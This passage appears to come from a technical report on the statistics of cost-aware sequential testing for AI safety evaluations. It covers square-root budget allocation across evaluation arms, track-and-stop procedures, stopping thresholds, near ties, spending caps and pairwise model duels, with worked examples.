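Let arm a have weight wₐ, standard deviation σₐ, price cₐ and Nₐ runs. The variance of the estimated difference between the scores is

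V = Σ wₐ²σₐ²/Nₐ.

As in the earlier comparison of Models C and D, the alternative world that is hardest to exclude differs a little from the actual one on every arm. The evidence against it is gap²/(2V). For that evidence to reach d(δ, 1 − δ), the evaluator must reduce V to gap²/(2d(δ, 1 − δ)).

The rest repeats the argument for two arms. The last dollar spent on each arm should lower V by the same amount, wₐ²σₐ²/(Nₐ²cₐ), so

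Nₐ is proportional to wₐσₐ/√cₐ.

If S is the sum over all arms of weight × standard deviation × √price, the least average bill is about

2S²/gap² × d(δ, 1 − δ),

and each arm's share of the money is its own term in S divided by S. With every price set to 1, this is the formula of Russac and colleagues. With one evaluation and equal variances, it is the two-arm formula of Kanarios and colleagues.

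Survey statisticians have long used the version without prices, called Neyman allocation. *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation* (2026) adds prices to estimate the answers to database queries when some groups of records cost more to sample than others. It derives the same square root of the price and the same squared sum in the total cost. The approach is therefore well tested, and only its use for comparing AI models is new. The formula assumes that the two models' runs are independent, so it leaves out any saving from giving both models the same prompts.

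### A worked example

In a new example, Model A fails in 10% of automated prompts, 20% of agentic runs and 50% of red-teaming sessions. Model B fails in 10%, 10% and 20%. The standard deviations are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for A and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for B. An automated prompt costs $1, an agentic run $100 and a red-teaming session $400. Delta is 5%.

Suppose first that the weights are 0.2 for prompts, 0.3 for agentic runs and 0.5 for red-teaming. The risk scores are 33% and 15%, a gap of 18 points. Adding the two models' standard deviations on each evaluation gives

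S = 0.2 × 0.6 × √1 + 0.3 × 0.7 × √100 + 0.5 × 0.9 × √400 = 11.22,

and the least average bill is about 2 × 11.22²/0.18² × 2.65, or $20,600.

The table compares this split with two simpler ones. One gives every arm the same number of runs, and the other assigns runs in proportion to weight times standard deviation, ignoring price. The table repeats the comparison with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for which the gap is 6 points. The run counts are totals for both models.

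| Weights and split | Prompts | Agentic runs | Red-teaming sessions | Least average bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2, 0.3, 0.5** | | | | |
| Square-root rule | 220 | 39 | 41 | $20,600 |
| Equal runs | 43 | 43 | 43 | $21,700 |
| Ignoring price | 15 | 27 | 57 | $25,700 |
| **0.6, 0.3, 0.1** | | | | |
| Square-root rule | 2,258 | 132 | 28 | $26,700 |
| Equal runs | 269 | 269 | 269 | $134,800 |
| Ignoring price | 350 | 204 | 87 | $55,700 |

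With the first weights, the square-root rule saves only 5% compared with equal runs. With the second, equal runs cost five times as much. The ratio of the two bills is

(Σ wₐ²σₐ²)(Σ cₐ) / (Σ wₐσₐ√cₐ)²,

which equals 1 when wₐσₐ/√cₐ is the same for every arm. In that case the square-root rule itself calls for equal runs.

The first weights come close to this, because the expensive evaluations also matter most. For the four agentic and red-teaming arms, which take 99% of the money, wₐσₐ/√cₐ lies between 0.009 and 0.0125. Equal runs give prompts too few runs, but this does little harm. Ignoring price is worse than dividing the runs equally, because it buys 57 red-teaming sessions when 41 would be enough.

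With the second weights, the cheapest evaluation, the prompts at $1 each, has most of the weight. For its arms, wₐσₐ/√cₐ is 0.18, compared with 0.002 or 0.0025 for red-teaming. Measuring the prompts precisely enough takes many runs, and under equal division the evaluator must buy just as many red-teaming sessions. Those 269 sessions cost about $108,000, or 80% of the bill, for an evaluation with a tenth of the weight. Under the square-root rule, the evaluator buys 28 sessions and makes up the lost precision by running more prompts.

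The automated prompts get the most runs under either set of weights, even though both models fail on them equally often. The evaluator doesn't know that the rates are equal, so a difference could still reverse the ranking until the runs show that it is small, especially when prompts carry 60% of the weight.

All six bills are minimums calculated with the bell-curve approximation, and a real procedure spends more before it stops. The approximation is rough when an arm has only about 20 runs. With the exact divergence for yes/no results, the first two bills rise to about $22,800 and $23,000, so most of the 5% saving disappears. An evaluator whose expensive tests have most of the weight could simply run every test the same number of times.

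### How much the evaluator can decide in advance

Under the square-root rule, the gap between the two models' scores affects the total cost but not the share of the money that goes to each test. An evaluator who knew the standard deviations could work out the best split for a weighted score before the first run, and would need the results only to decide when to stop.

Kaufmann and colleagues proved that this approach is optimal for small delta when there are two bell-curve arms with known variances and equal prices. Their procedure fixes each arm's share of the runs in advance and adapts only the stopping time. Adusumilli (2022), in *How to sample and when to stop sampling*, reached a similar conclusion without fixing delta. For two treatments with equal prices, he minimised the worst-case combined loss from wrong choices and testing costs, and found that the best split is again fixed in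 advance. In the least favourable case, deciding when to stop based on the results takes 40% fewer observations on average than a fixed-length test with the same quality of decision.

An evaluator doesn't know the standard deviations of yes/no results in advance, because they depend on the failure rates that the tests are meant to measure. This often matters little, because the standard deviation is between 0.3 and 0.5 for any failure rate between 10% and 90%. In the worked example, an evaluator who knew only the weights and prices could treat all the standard deviations as equal and buy runs in proportion to weight/√price. The minimum bill would then be about $21,100 with the first weights and $27,700 with the second, which is 2% to 4% more than with the best split. Most of the achievable saving therefore comes from using the weights and prices, which the evaluator knows before testing starts.

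Tracking the best split as results arrive is worthwhile when some failures are rare and others common. Suppose two evaluations have the same weight and price, but both models fail about 0.1% of the time on one and 30% of the time on the other. The standard deviations are then 0.03 and 0.46, and running the two evaluations equally often costs about 76% more than using the best split.

A simpler alternative is to estimate the standard deviations once, from a small pilot. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes this for deciding how often to repeat each question. The evaluator asks every question a few times, estimates how much the model's performance varies on each, and divides the remaining queries accordingly. The method doesn't use prices because it counts every query the same.

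Estimates from a small pilot can be misleading. If a model fails 2% of the time, a pilot of 20 runs has a 67% chance of finding no failures. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula assigns no more runs to that arm. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work by Cai and Rafi showing that errors from a small pilot can make the estimated split less efficient than equal runs. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) gives a condition under which a two-stage design has a smaller estimation error than equal division. If the variances differ at all, the two-stage design has the smaller error once the experiment is large enough, but the gain is small when the variances are similar.

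The estimates can also come from a cheaper model. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small language model to predict how variable a larger one's results would be on each group of exam questions. Splitting the budget by those predictions reduced the mean squared error to about 84% of that from uniform sampling, close to the result with the true variances. Taking equal numbers of questions from each group reduced it only to about 91%. A safety evaluator could use the previous model's failure rates in the same way and correct the estimates as results for the new model come in.

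Graded results, such as an expert's rating from 0 to 4, raise another difficulty because their variance doesn't follow from their average. *Dealing with Unknown Variances in Best-Arm Identification* (2022) analyses this for bell-curve results. When the variance is unknown, an alternative world can have both a different average and a larger variance, which makes it harder to exclude. Each run then supplies 0.35 units of evidence instead of 0.5 against a shift of one standard deviation, but the loss is under 1% when the shift is a tenth of a standard deviation. Not knowing the variance therefore adds little to the cost of close comparisons, which need the most runs.

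Tracking matters most when the best split depends on the gaps. This happens with three or more models, where the evaluator should spend little on clear losers but doesn't know at first which they are. It also happens with two models if "safer" means a lower failure rate on every evaluation. In the earlier comparison of Models C and D, 96% of the runs had to go to the evaluation with the smallest gap, and the evaluator can only learn which one that is from the results.

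## Running track-and-stop and knowing when to stop

Track-and-stop applies the best split without knowing the failure rates in advance.

### The procedure step by step

These steps follow the price-aware version by Kanarios and colleagues, except that step 3 uses the shares for a weighted risk score.

1. Run a pilot, with a few runs on every arm.
2. Estimate each arm's failure rate and average price from all its results so far.
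3. Put the estimates into the square-root rule to get each arm's best share of the money.
4. If any arm has had fewer than about √t runs, where t is the total number of runs so far, run the arm with the fewest.
5. Otherwise, run the arm whose share of the money spent is furthest below its best share.
6. Calculate the likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures the evidence that the leading model really is safer. If it exceeds the threshold, stop and name that model. If not, go back to step 2.

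The earlier worked example used weights of 0.2 for automated prompts, 0.3 for agentic runs and 0.5 for red-teaming, with costs of $1, $100 and $400 per run, respectively. Suppose the pilot has ten runs on each of the six arms and the observed failure rates happen to match the true rates. The pilot costs $10,020, about half the lowest possible average cost of the whole comparison.

| Arm | Best share of money | Share after the pilot |
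|---|---|---|
| Prompts, Model A | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Prompts, Model B | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Agentic runs, Model A | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| Agentic runs, Model B | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Red-teaming, Model A | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| Red-teaming, Model B | 35.7% | 39.9% |

No arm is below √60, or about 8 runs, so step 5 applies. Red-teaming of Model A is furthest behind, so it gets the next session. If the estimates didn't change, it would also get the session after that, followed by an agentic run on Model A. In practice, each result shifts the estimates a little, which changes the shares.

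### Why every arm needs forced runs

Without step 4, one unlucky pilot could keep the procedure from ever stopping. Suppose automated prompts have a weight of 0.6, Model A leads by 6 points overall, and A has no failures in 20 pilot prompts, so the square-root rule assigns A no more prompts. If A's true failure rate on prompts were 10%, its lead would vanish, because 0.6 × 10% is 6 points. Twenty runs without a failure give only 20 × 0.105 = 2.1 units of evidence against that possibility. Further runs on the other arms can't rule it out, so the statistic would stay too low to stop however much the evaluator spent.

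Garivier and Kaufmann found that forced runs rarely made a difference in their simulations but were sometimes essential. When the second- and third-best arms are equal, for example, a procedure without forced runs has a positive probability of never ending.

Forcing exploration at a rate of √t is a compromise. Kanarios and colleagues explain that with too little exploration, spending settles on shares based on bad estimates, while too much makes the procedure little better than an equal split. In their simulations, they had to raise the rate by a constant factor because random prices added noise. Even then, a bad start occasionally led to extraordinarily long experiments, which distorted the averages.

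The forced exploration rule ignores the price of a run, so it can be expensive when prices differ as much as they do here. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best split called for about 2,400 runs, of which only 28 were red-teaming sessions. But by run 2,400, forced exploration requires about 46 sessions on each model, or 92 in total. The extra 64 sessions cost $25,600, nearly as much as the lowest possible average bill of $26,700. An evaluator could make the required number of runs grow more slowly for expensive arms. Kanarios and colleagues use the √t rate to prove that the average bill approaches the minimum. A weaker result, about the bill in almost every individual experiment, only requires that the number of runs on each arm keep growing.

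### Two ways to track the best shares

The target shares change as the estimates improve, and Garivier and Kaufmann describe two ways to follow the shares. For simplicity, their version counts runs instead of money.

*C-tracking* adds up each arm's targets so far and runs the arm that is furthest behind its total. It keeps each target at or above a minimum share of 1/(2√(K² + t)), where K is the number of arms and t is the number of runs so far, so it needs no separate forced runs. With six arms and 100 runs, the minimum is about 4%.

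*D-tracking* multiplies the latest target by the number of runs so far and ignores earlier targets. It forces a run when an arm has had fewer than √t − K/2 runs.

Suppose there are two arms, and the first arm's target is 70% of runs for the first 100 runs, until new results change it to 50%. The first arm has had 70 runs by then, which is 20 more than the new target. D-tracking gives the next 40 runs to the second arm, so that each has 70. C-tracking keeps the earlier imbalance and alternates between the arms from then on, so after 140 runs the first arm has 90 and the second has 50.

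Both methods reach the best split in the long run, and Garivier and Kaufmann found D-tracking slightly more efficient in practice. C-tracking is safer when several splits are equally good, because D-tracking may keep jumping between them. Kaufmann and Koolen (2018), in *Mixture Martingales Revisited with Applications to Sequential Tests and Confidence Intervals*, proved that D-tracking reaches the lowest average number of runs for a wide range of questions as delta shrinks. The proof assumes the best split is unique and changes smoothly with the failure rates. The square-root rule gives a single best split for a weighted score, so an evaluator comparing two scores can use either method.

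### Calculating the likelihood-ratio statistic

The statistic compares two explanations of the results. In one, each model has its own failure rate. In the other, both have the same rate. For models A and B with N₁ and N₂ runs and observed failure rates of p₁ and p₂, it is

Z = N₁ d(p₁, p) + N₂ d(p₂, p),

where p is the failure rate in all the runs combined. This is the same measure of evidence as in the lower bound, with observed rates in place of true ones and the number of runs so far in place of the average.

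In AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. If a completed attack counts as a failure of safety, the combined rate is 9/20, or 45%, and

d(0.7, 0.45) = 0.7 log(0.7/0.45) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.55) = 0.127,

d(0.2, 0.45) = 0.2 log(0.2/0.45) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.55) = 0.138,

Z = 10 × 0.127 + 10 × 0.138 = 2.65.

The results are therefore about 14 times as probable under the best-fitting separate rates as under the best-fitting common rate. That sounds convincing, but the separate rates have an unfair advantage because the calculation picks them after seeing the results. They always fit at least as well as a common rate, even when the models are equally dangerous. (It is a coincidence that 2.65 is also the least average evidence for a delta of 5%.)

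For yes/no results, Garivier and Kaufmann proved that an evaluator choosing among K models on one evaluation can stop when Z exceeds

log(2t(K − 1)/δ).

With two models, 20 runs and a delta of 5%, the threshold is log 800, or 6.68. The statistic is still below that, so the evaluator can't yet call GPT-5.5 safer on this test. If the success rates stayed at 70% and 20%, the statistic would pass the threshold after about 60 runs, 30 on each model. The statistic would then be 7.95 and the threshold 7.78. The lower bound for the same rates is 20 runs on average, so the proved rule needs about three times the minimum here.

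The threshold rises slowly with the number of runs. For two models and a delta of 5%, it is 8.3 after 100 runs and 12.9 after 10,000.

### Why the evaluator can check after every run

Repeated checks make an ordinary significance test unreliable. If two models are equally safe and the evaluator keeps testing, Z will eventually pass any constant threshold by chance. The rising threshold prevents this, much as a fair game limits a gambler's chance of a large win. Someone who enters such a game with $1 and never borrows has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20, however long the game lasts and however often they count their money. Kaufmann and Koolen build their thresholds from such fair games, called martingales. Garivier and Kaufmann's threshold can be explained in the same way.

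Suppose B is safer but the procedure stops and names A. It has then wrongly ruled out the true failure rates. When the statistic passes the threshold, the results are therefore at least 2t/δ times as probable under the best-fitting rates as under the true ones.

The best-fitting rates depend on the results, so this ratio isn't a fair game. The proof replaces them with a weighted average over all possible failure rates, using weights fixed before testing starts. For n results from one arm, the probability under the best-fitting rate is at most 2√n times the probability under this average. With two arms, the product of the two factors is at most 2t. So the results are still at least 1/δ times as probable under the average as under the truth.

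The new ratio starts at 1. If the true rates are constant and the runs are independent, its expected value after the next run equals its current value. With a delta of 5%, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the chance of wrongly naming A is also at most 5%. With K models, the factor K − 1 accounts for the number of possible wrong answers.

Garivier and Kaufmann thought the proved threshold was higher than necessary. Their simulations suggested that even a lower threshold, log((log t + 1)/δ), which they had not proved valid, was too cautious. In the network example, this lower threshold would stop the test after about 34 runs instead of 60. An evaluator who uses it for a release decision has only simulations to support the error limit.

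### A poor split wastes money but doesn't cause wrong answers

In the gambling comparison, every bet is fair whichever arm the evaluator runs next, so the limit on wrong verdicts holds for any sampling rule. The proof doesn't use the square-root rule. If the estimated shares are badly wrong, the evaluator pays for runs that supply little evidence and the test takes longer, but the chance of a wrong verdict stays below delta.

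An evaluator can change how it allocates evaluations without needing a new stopping threshold. For example, a laboratory can run automated prompts a thousand at a time, continue with agentic runs while its red-teamers are unavailable, or replace the whole tracking step with a fixed split. It can also change the split halfway through.

The evaluator must choose each run before seeing its result and count every result. Throwing out an inconvenient red-teaming session as "not representative" breaks the guarantee. Naming the current leader when the money runs out also breaks it, because the 5% limit covers only verdicts that the stopping rule produces. An evaluator with a hard budget should therefore allow for the test ending without a verdict. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the failure rates change during testing.

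### The threshold for a weighted score

The threshold log(2t(K − 1)/δ) applies when the evaluator compares single arms. A weighted score combines several arms, and chance errors in all of them can add up to a misleading gap. For weighted scores, the statistic is the least evidence against any set of failure rates that would tie or reverse the two scores. This is again about gap²/(2V), using the estimated gap and variance.

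Kaufmann and Koolen proved a general threshold that covers this case:

3 Σ log(1 + log Nₐ) + K × T(log(1/δ)/K).

Nₐ is the number of runs on arm a, K is now the total number of arms, and T is a function defined in the paper. For large x, T(x) is close to x, so the threshold approaches log(1/δ) as δ shrinks. At ordinary values of δ, the threshold is far higher. With six arms and a δ of 5%, the second term alone is about 48, compared with a theoretical minimum of 2.65.

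Their paper also gives a version of the threshold for finding the best single arm and notes that it is lower than Garivier and Kaufmann's when t is large. For two arms and a delta of 5%, it becomes lower only after more than 10¹⁶ runs. After 60 runs, it is about 29, while Garivier and Kaufmann's is 7.8.

Extending the argument about averaged failure rates gives a cheaper threshold for a weighted score. Each arm contributes its own factor of 2√Nₐ, so the evaluator can stop when the statistic exceeds

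log(1/δ) + Σ log(2√Nₐ).

The limit on wrong verdicts still holds exactly, and the evaluator can still choose the arms in any order.

A third option is to fix the split in advance and buy runs in identical batches. For the worked example, a batch could contain six prompts, one agentic run and one red-teaming session on each model, at a total cost of $1,012. These proportions are so close to the best split that they raise the minimum bill by only about 1%. Each batch gives one estimate of the gap between the scores, so the batches behave like a single arm. If the estimates follow a bell curve with a known variance, a method that Herbert Robbins published in 1970 allows the evaluator to stop after n batches when the statistic exceeds

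(1 + 4/n)(log(1/δ) + ½ log(1 + n/4)).

The evaluator chooses the 4 beforehand, and this value suits a test of a few dozen batches. The table shows the rough cost of each threshold, assuming evidence accumulates at its average rate.

| Stopping rule | Evidence needed | Approximate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 2.65 | $20,600 |
| Identical batches | 4.6 | $36,000 |
| Sum of log(2√Nₐ) terms | 24.5 | $190,000 |
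| General threshold of Kaufmann and Koolen | 85 | $660,000 |

The threshold affects the cost far more than the split does. In this example, the square-root rule saves 5% compared with equal runs, whereas the most general threshold multiplies the cost by 32. The error limit for identical batches is only approximate, because the evaluator must estimate the variance and yes/no results don't follow a bell curve exactly. Batches are still the most practical of these rules for comparing two models on a realistic budget.

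### How the procedure performed in simulations

Garivier and Kaufmann compared five methods on two problems with yes/no results and a delta of 10%. The first problem had four options, with success rates of 50%, 45%, 43% and 40%. The second had five, with rates of 30%, 21%, 20%, 19% and 18%. The table gives the average number of draws over 3,000 simulated experiments.

| Method | Four options | Five options |
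|---|---|---|
| Track-and-stop, best challenger | 3,968 | 1,370 |
| Track-and-stop, D-tracking | 4,052 | 1,406 |
| Chernoff-Racing | 4,516 | 3,078 |
| KL-LUCB | 8,437 | 2,716 |
| KL-Racing | 9,590 | 3,334 |

The two racing methods draw every remaining option equally often and drop options as they fall behind. KL-Racing drops an option when its confidence interval no longer overlaps the leader's, and Chernoff-Racing drops one when the likelihood-ratio statistic passes the threshold. Like KL-Racing, KL-LUCB uses confidence intervals. Apart from forced runs, the "best challenger" version of track-and-stop draws only the leader or its closest rival. It did slightly better than D-tracking, though Garivier and Kaufmann offered no formal justification for it.

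In the first problem, most of the improvement came from the statistic, not from tracking. Replacing separate confidence intervals with the likelihood ratio cut the draws from 9,590 to 4,516, and tracking the best shares then cut them only to 4,052. Theory predicts a factor of about two for two options with equal numbers of draws, because keeping two intervals apart takes twice as much evidence as the joint statistic. In the second problem, the same replacement saved only 8%, and tracking more than halved the remaining draws. One option was well ahead in that problem, and the best split gave it more draws than any other.

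Neither result carries over fully to a comparison of two models on one evaluation, where there are no weak options to neglect. Track-and-stop with D-tracking also used around 2.4 times as many draws as the theoretical lower bounds, which are about 1,740 and 575 for these two problems.

Kanarios and colleagues also tested their simpler procedure, Chernoff-Overlap. At each step it runs the arm with the smallest value of Nₐ√cₐ, where cₐ is the arm's average price so far, and it drops an arm once the likelihood ratio against the leader passes the threshold. When results followed a bell curve, it finished 1,000 simulated experiments in 85 seconds, while price-aware track-and-stop took 1,712 seconds.

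Computing time matters little for safety testing, because even the slower procedure took about two seconds per complete experiment, while a single agentic run can last for hours. Chernoff-Overlap is easy to implement and check, which is a better reason for a laboratory to use it than its speed. It sometimes spends less, which the paper attributes partly to its stopping earlier with less confidence. The paper measured spending in experiments with a delta of one in a million, far stricter than most evaluators would choose.

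### Comparing models in pairs

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) is the closest published application to AI models. It uses duels to find the best of several language models. In each duel, two models answer the same request, a judge picks the better answer, and the evaluator pays for both answers. A safety evaluator could ask the judge to pick the safer answer instead.

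The method assumes that the evaluator knows the prices, that duels are independent and that one model would beat each of the others more than half the time. The other models need not form a consistent ranking. In data on image-related tasks from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash usually beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which usually beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which usually beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp usually beat them all, so the last assumption still held.

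Prices affect which duels are worth buying, because a model that loses to any rival can't be the best. In a simulated example, Model 1 beat Model 2 in 63% of duels and Model 3 in 65%, and Model 2 beat Model 3 in 60%. An answer from Model 1 cost four times as much as one from either of the others. The best split that ignored prices had duels between Model 1 and each rival. The split that accounted for prices had no duels between Models 1 and 3. Instead, 63% of its duels were between Models 2 and 3, the cheapest pair, and the rest were between Models 1 and 2. The duels between Models 2 and 3 were enough to rule out Model 3.

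The savings were much smaller on four sets of Chatbot Arena data. Gharat and colleagues simulated 100 experiments on each set, using the recorded win rates, the models' prices and a delta of 10⁻¹⁰. The table shows the average costs.

| Task | Ignoring prices | Counting prices | Counting prices, with confidence-interval stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | 2,931 | 2,823 | 1,461 |
| Text to text | 22.8 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
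| Vision | 78.9 | 77.0 | 42.6 |
| Search | 1,079 | 1,015 | 973 |

Taking prices into account cut the cost by 2% to 6%. The cost fell on all four tasks, but the 99.7% confidence intervals of the two versions overlapped on each. Changing the stopping rule saved much more on three of the tasks. The third version chose duels in the same way but used confidence intervals to decide when to stop, which cut the cost by a further 40% to 48% on those tasks and by 4% on search. The first two versions used a threshold adapted from Kaufmann and Koolen. That threshold starts high, which makes it difficult to stop early.

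The extremely small δ also makes these figures a limited guide to ordinary testing. At one in ten billion, log(1/δ) is 23, compared with 3 at 5%, so the fixed part of the threshold is a smaller share of the total and the procedure looks closer to the minimum cost than it would at 5%. Few evaluators would pay for that much certainty, since the judge's error rate is far higher than one in ten billion.

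With only two models there is one possible pair, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose which pair to duel and only the stopping rule matters. Duels also don't measure failure rates. If both models refuse every harmful request but the judge prefers the wording of one model's refusals, that model can win 90% of the duels without being any safer.

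## Small samples, near ties and rare failures

Track-and-stop is cost-optimal only in the limit as delta, the allowed error probability, goes to zero. Evaluators usually set delta at 5% or 1%, and at those levels a conventional test can cost less.

### The bill at a delta of 5%

Suppose Model A fails in 30% of runs of a single evaluation and Model B in 20%. A run costs $400 on A and $100 on B. The standard deviations are 0.458 and 0.4, so with the square-root rule

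S = 0.458 × √400 + 0.4 × √100 = 13.17,

and each unit of evidence costs 2S²/gap² = 2 × 13.17²/0.1², or about $34,700. The bill for any procedure is roughly this price times the evidence it needs before it stops.

The lower bound requires 2.65 units, or about $92,000. With its proved threshold, log(2t/δ), track-and-stop stops after 1,860 runs, when the evaluator has gathered about 11.2 units. Runs cost $209 on average under this split, so the total is $389,000. With the lower threshold that Garivier and Kaufmann simulated but didn't prove, log((log t + 1)/δ), testing stops after about 840 runs, at 5.05 units and $175,000.

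In a fixed-size test, the evaluator chooses the number of runs beforehand and names a model as safer only if it leads by at least 1.645 standard errors. This keeps the chance of a wrong verdict at or below 5%, whatever the true rates are. To also have a 95% chance of reaching a verdict, the evaluator needs enough runs for the true gap to equal 3.29 standard errors. That takes 3.29²/2 = 5.41 units of evidence, or about $188,000, which is less than half the cost of track-and-stop with the proved threshold and about 7% more than with the unproved one.

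All these figures are approximate because they use the bell-curve formula, assume that evidence accumulates at its average rate, and leave out forced runs. With the exact divergence for yes/no results, the lower bound falls to about $88,000.

A fixed-size test that always picks the leader is cheaper still. It costs $47,000, about half the lower bound, for a 5% chance of error at this gap. This is consistent with the bound, which Garivier and Kaufmann proved for procedures that keep the chance of error within delta at every possible gap. If the true rates were 30% and 28%, the $47,000 test would pick the wrong model about 38% of the time.

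The more cautious fixed-size test also has a weakness, because the evaluator must guess the gap before testing. The next table applies the test planned for a 10-point gap to different true rates. Its last column uses the batch rule from the previous section, with one run of A and two of B in each $600 batch. The constant in that rule is raised from 4 to 30 because the test needs hundreds of batches.

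| True rates (A, B) | Lower bound | Fixed-size test | Track-and-stop, proved | Track-and-stop, unproved | Identical batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 20% | $25,000 | $188,000 | $93,000 | $46,000 | $48,000 |
| 30%, 20% | $92,000 | $188,000 | $389,000 | $175,000 | $160,000 |
| 30%, 25% | $386,000 | $188,000, but a verdict only half the time | $1.9 million | $760,000 | $730,000 |

When the true gap is 20 points, the fixed-size test costs twice as much as track-and-stop with the proved threshold. When the gap is 5 points, the money runs out with no verdict about half the time. An evaluator with good information about the gap, perhaps from the previous release, can reasonably plan a fixed-size test. Without that information, identical batches are the better choice here. They adapt to the gap and cost less than the fixed-size test even when that test was planned for the correct gap, though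 their error limit is only approximate.

In this example, evaluations using the proved threshold still cost twice the minimum at a delta of 0.02%. To get within 10% of the minimum cost, the evaluator would have to set delta at about 10⁻⁴⁶. Other problems behave similarly. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (2020) cites a problem of testing whether the lowest average falls below a limit, where the limiting theory did not yet describe track-and-stop at a delta of 10⁻²⁰.

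Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of (Sticky) Track-and-Stop*, proved the first upper limit on the procedure's average number of runs that holds at any delta. Their formula adds a term that grows like t^(3/4), with large constants, to the familiar ones. For failure rates of 30% and 20%, it gives more than 10¹⁷ runs, even if the evaluator already knows that both rates lie between 10% and 50%. This confirms that the average is finite but is no help in setting a budget. The practical case for track-and-stop at moderate delta rests on simulations, where, as Poiani and colleagues note, it has repeatedly done well against other bandit algorithms. Those results don't show how it compares with a planned fixed-size test.

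### Near ties

Halving the gap between the two models' failure rates quadruples the cost. If both models fail in about 25% of runs and the prices stay at $400 and $100, the lower bound on the cost is $89,000 for a gap of 10 percentage points, $2.2 million for 2 points and $8.9 million for 1 point.

If the two models are exactly equally safe, testing may never end. The argument that limits wrong verdicts to 5% also limits the chance of stopping in a tie to 5%, so at least 95% of such comparisons would go on for ever. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) points out that the expected number of runs grows without limit as the gap approaches zero, yet someone who knew that all the options were tied could pick any of them without any runs. The evaluator doesn't know whether the models are tied, and no amount of testing can prove an exact tie.

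A margin helps because the evaluator then only has to show that Model B is not worse than Model A by more than that margin. If both models have a true failure rate of 25%, the lower bound is $89,000 with a margin of 10 points and $358,000 with a margin of 5 points. But if B's true failure rate is higher than A's by exactly the margin, testing can again go on for ever.

The evaluator can avoid this by accepting either model whenever the two lie within the margin of each other. The evaluator then has to show either that A is at most 10 points worse than B or that B is at most 10 points worse than A. At least one of these claims is always true with 10 points or more to spare. The amount to spare is smallest when the models tie, so the cost is highest there. At failure rates near 25%, the batch rule would cost about $156,000 on average for a tie.

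Ordinary track-and-stop can lose its optimality when more than one answer is correct, because it may keep switching between answers and end up with a mix of runs that suits none of them. Sticky Track-and-Stop, which Degenne and Koolen proposed in 2019, ranks the answers in advance. At each step it finds the answers that would be cheapest to prove under at least one plausible set of rates, picks the highest-ranked, and chooses runs to prove it. The change makes little difference for two models, since the square-root rule gives the same split for both claims. It matters more with several models, because proving that one is good enough may need quite different runs from proving that another is.

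### When the money runs out

When a spending cap ends the test without a verdict, the results can still support a weaker claim. In the first example, a cap of $100,000 pays for 166 batches. If the observed rates are 30% for A and 20% for B, the batch rule gives a 95% interval for the gap that runs from B being 3 points worse to B being 23 points better. The evaluator can therefore report that B is at most 3 points worse than A. The evaluator can choose this margin after seeing the results because the interval holds at every moment of the test.

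An ordinary 95% interval for the same data would run from 2 to 18 points in B's favour, but it assumes a single look at the data, so an evaluator who has checked after every batch can't use it. The evaluator can instead reserve part of delta for a conventional final test at the cap. With 4% for the running checks and 1% for the final test, the total chance of a wrong verdict is still at most 5%. The final test requires a lead of 2.33 standard errors, or 9.7 points here, so the observed 10 points would be just enough to name B. The evaluator has to set the cap and the division of delta before the first run.

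In principle, a cap need not waste much information. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) argues that finding the best arm is no harder with a fixed budget than with fixed confidence, up to logarithmic factors. Those factors matter when the budget is a few hundred runs, as the gap between 2.65 and 11.2 units of evidence illustrates.

Whether a developer may release a new model after an inconclusive test is a policy decision. A small testing budget favours the developer if release is allowed unless testing shows the new model to be less safe, but it delays release if the developer must first show that the model is not worse by more than a set margin. A regulator who lets the developer set the budget should therefore also place the burden of proof on the developer.

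### Putting a price on a wrong verdict

Choosing a delta and a cap separately can lead to odd results, such as spending $2 million to separate two models whose difference hardly matters. *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification* (Harding and Kandasamy, 2025) avoids both choices by putting a price on mistakes and minimising the expected loss from a wrong answer plus the expected cost of testing.

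The analysis covers two kinds of loss. In the first, every wrong answer incurs the same loss. Let c be the cost of a run as a fraction of that loss and σ the standard deviation of a result. When the gap between the models is below about √(σ²c), no procedure can keep the worst-case expected total of testing costs and loss below a quarter of the loss from a wrong answer. Tossing a coin without testing gives an expected total of half that loss, so testing can at best halve the total at such gaps. Someone who knew the size of the gap would toss the coin.

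Suppose a run costs $250 on either model and a wrong answer costs $10 million. Then c is 0.000025. A yes/no result has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the critical gap is about a quarter of a percentage point.

The evaluator doesn't know the gap, so Harding and Kandasamy designed DBCARE, a procedure that limits testing. It runs each surviving option once per round and drops any that is clearly behind. With two options, it stops after at most 1/(2ec) rounds, where e is about 2.718, and names the leader even if the evidence is inconclusive. Total spending therefore can't exceed 1/e, or about 37%, of the cost of a mistake, which is $3.7 million in the example.

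The second kind of loss, called simple regret, is proportional to the gap when the choice is wrong. This fits safety comparisons better, since releasing a model that fails 0.1 percentage points more often does less harm than releasing one that fails 10 points more often. If each extra percentage point of failures costs $1 million, the critical gap is (σ²c)^(1/3), about 0.9 points, and DBCARE stops after spending at most about $940,000.

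The simulations used two options and set c at one ten-thousandth. A budget of 10 runs did badly at moderate gaps, and a budget of 500 wasted money at large ones. Fixed-confidence methods with delta at 10% or 1% did badly at small gaps, where they kept testing. DBCARE did well across the whole range, but its proven guarantee is too weak to offer real assurance. At this value of c, it guarantees only that the total cost is within a factor of about 2,300 of the lower bound.

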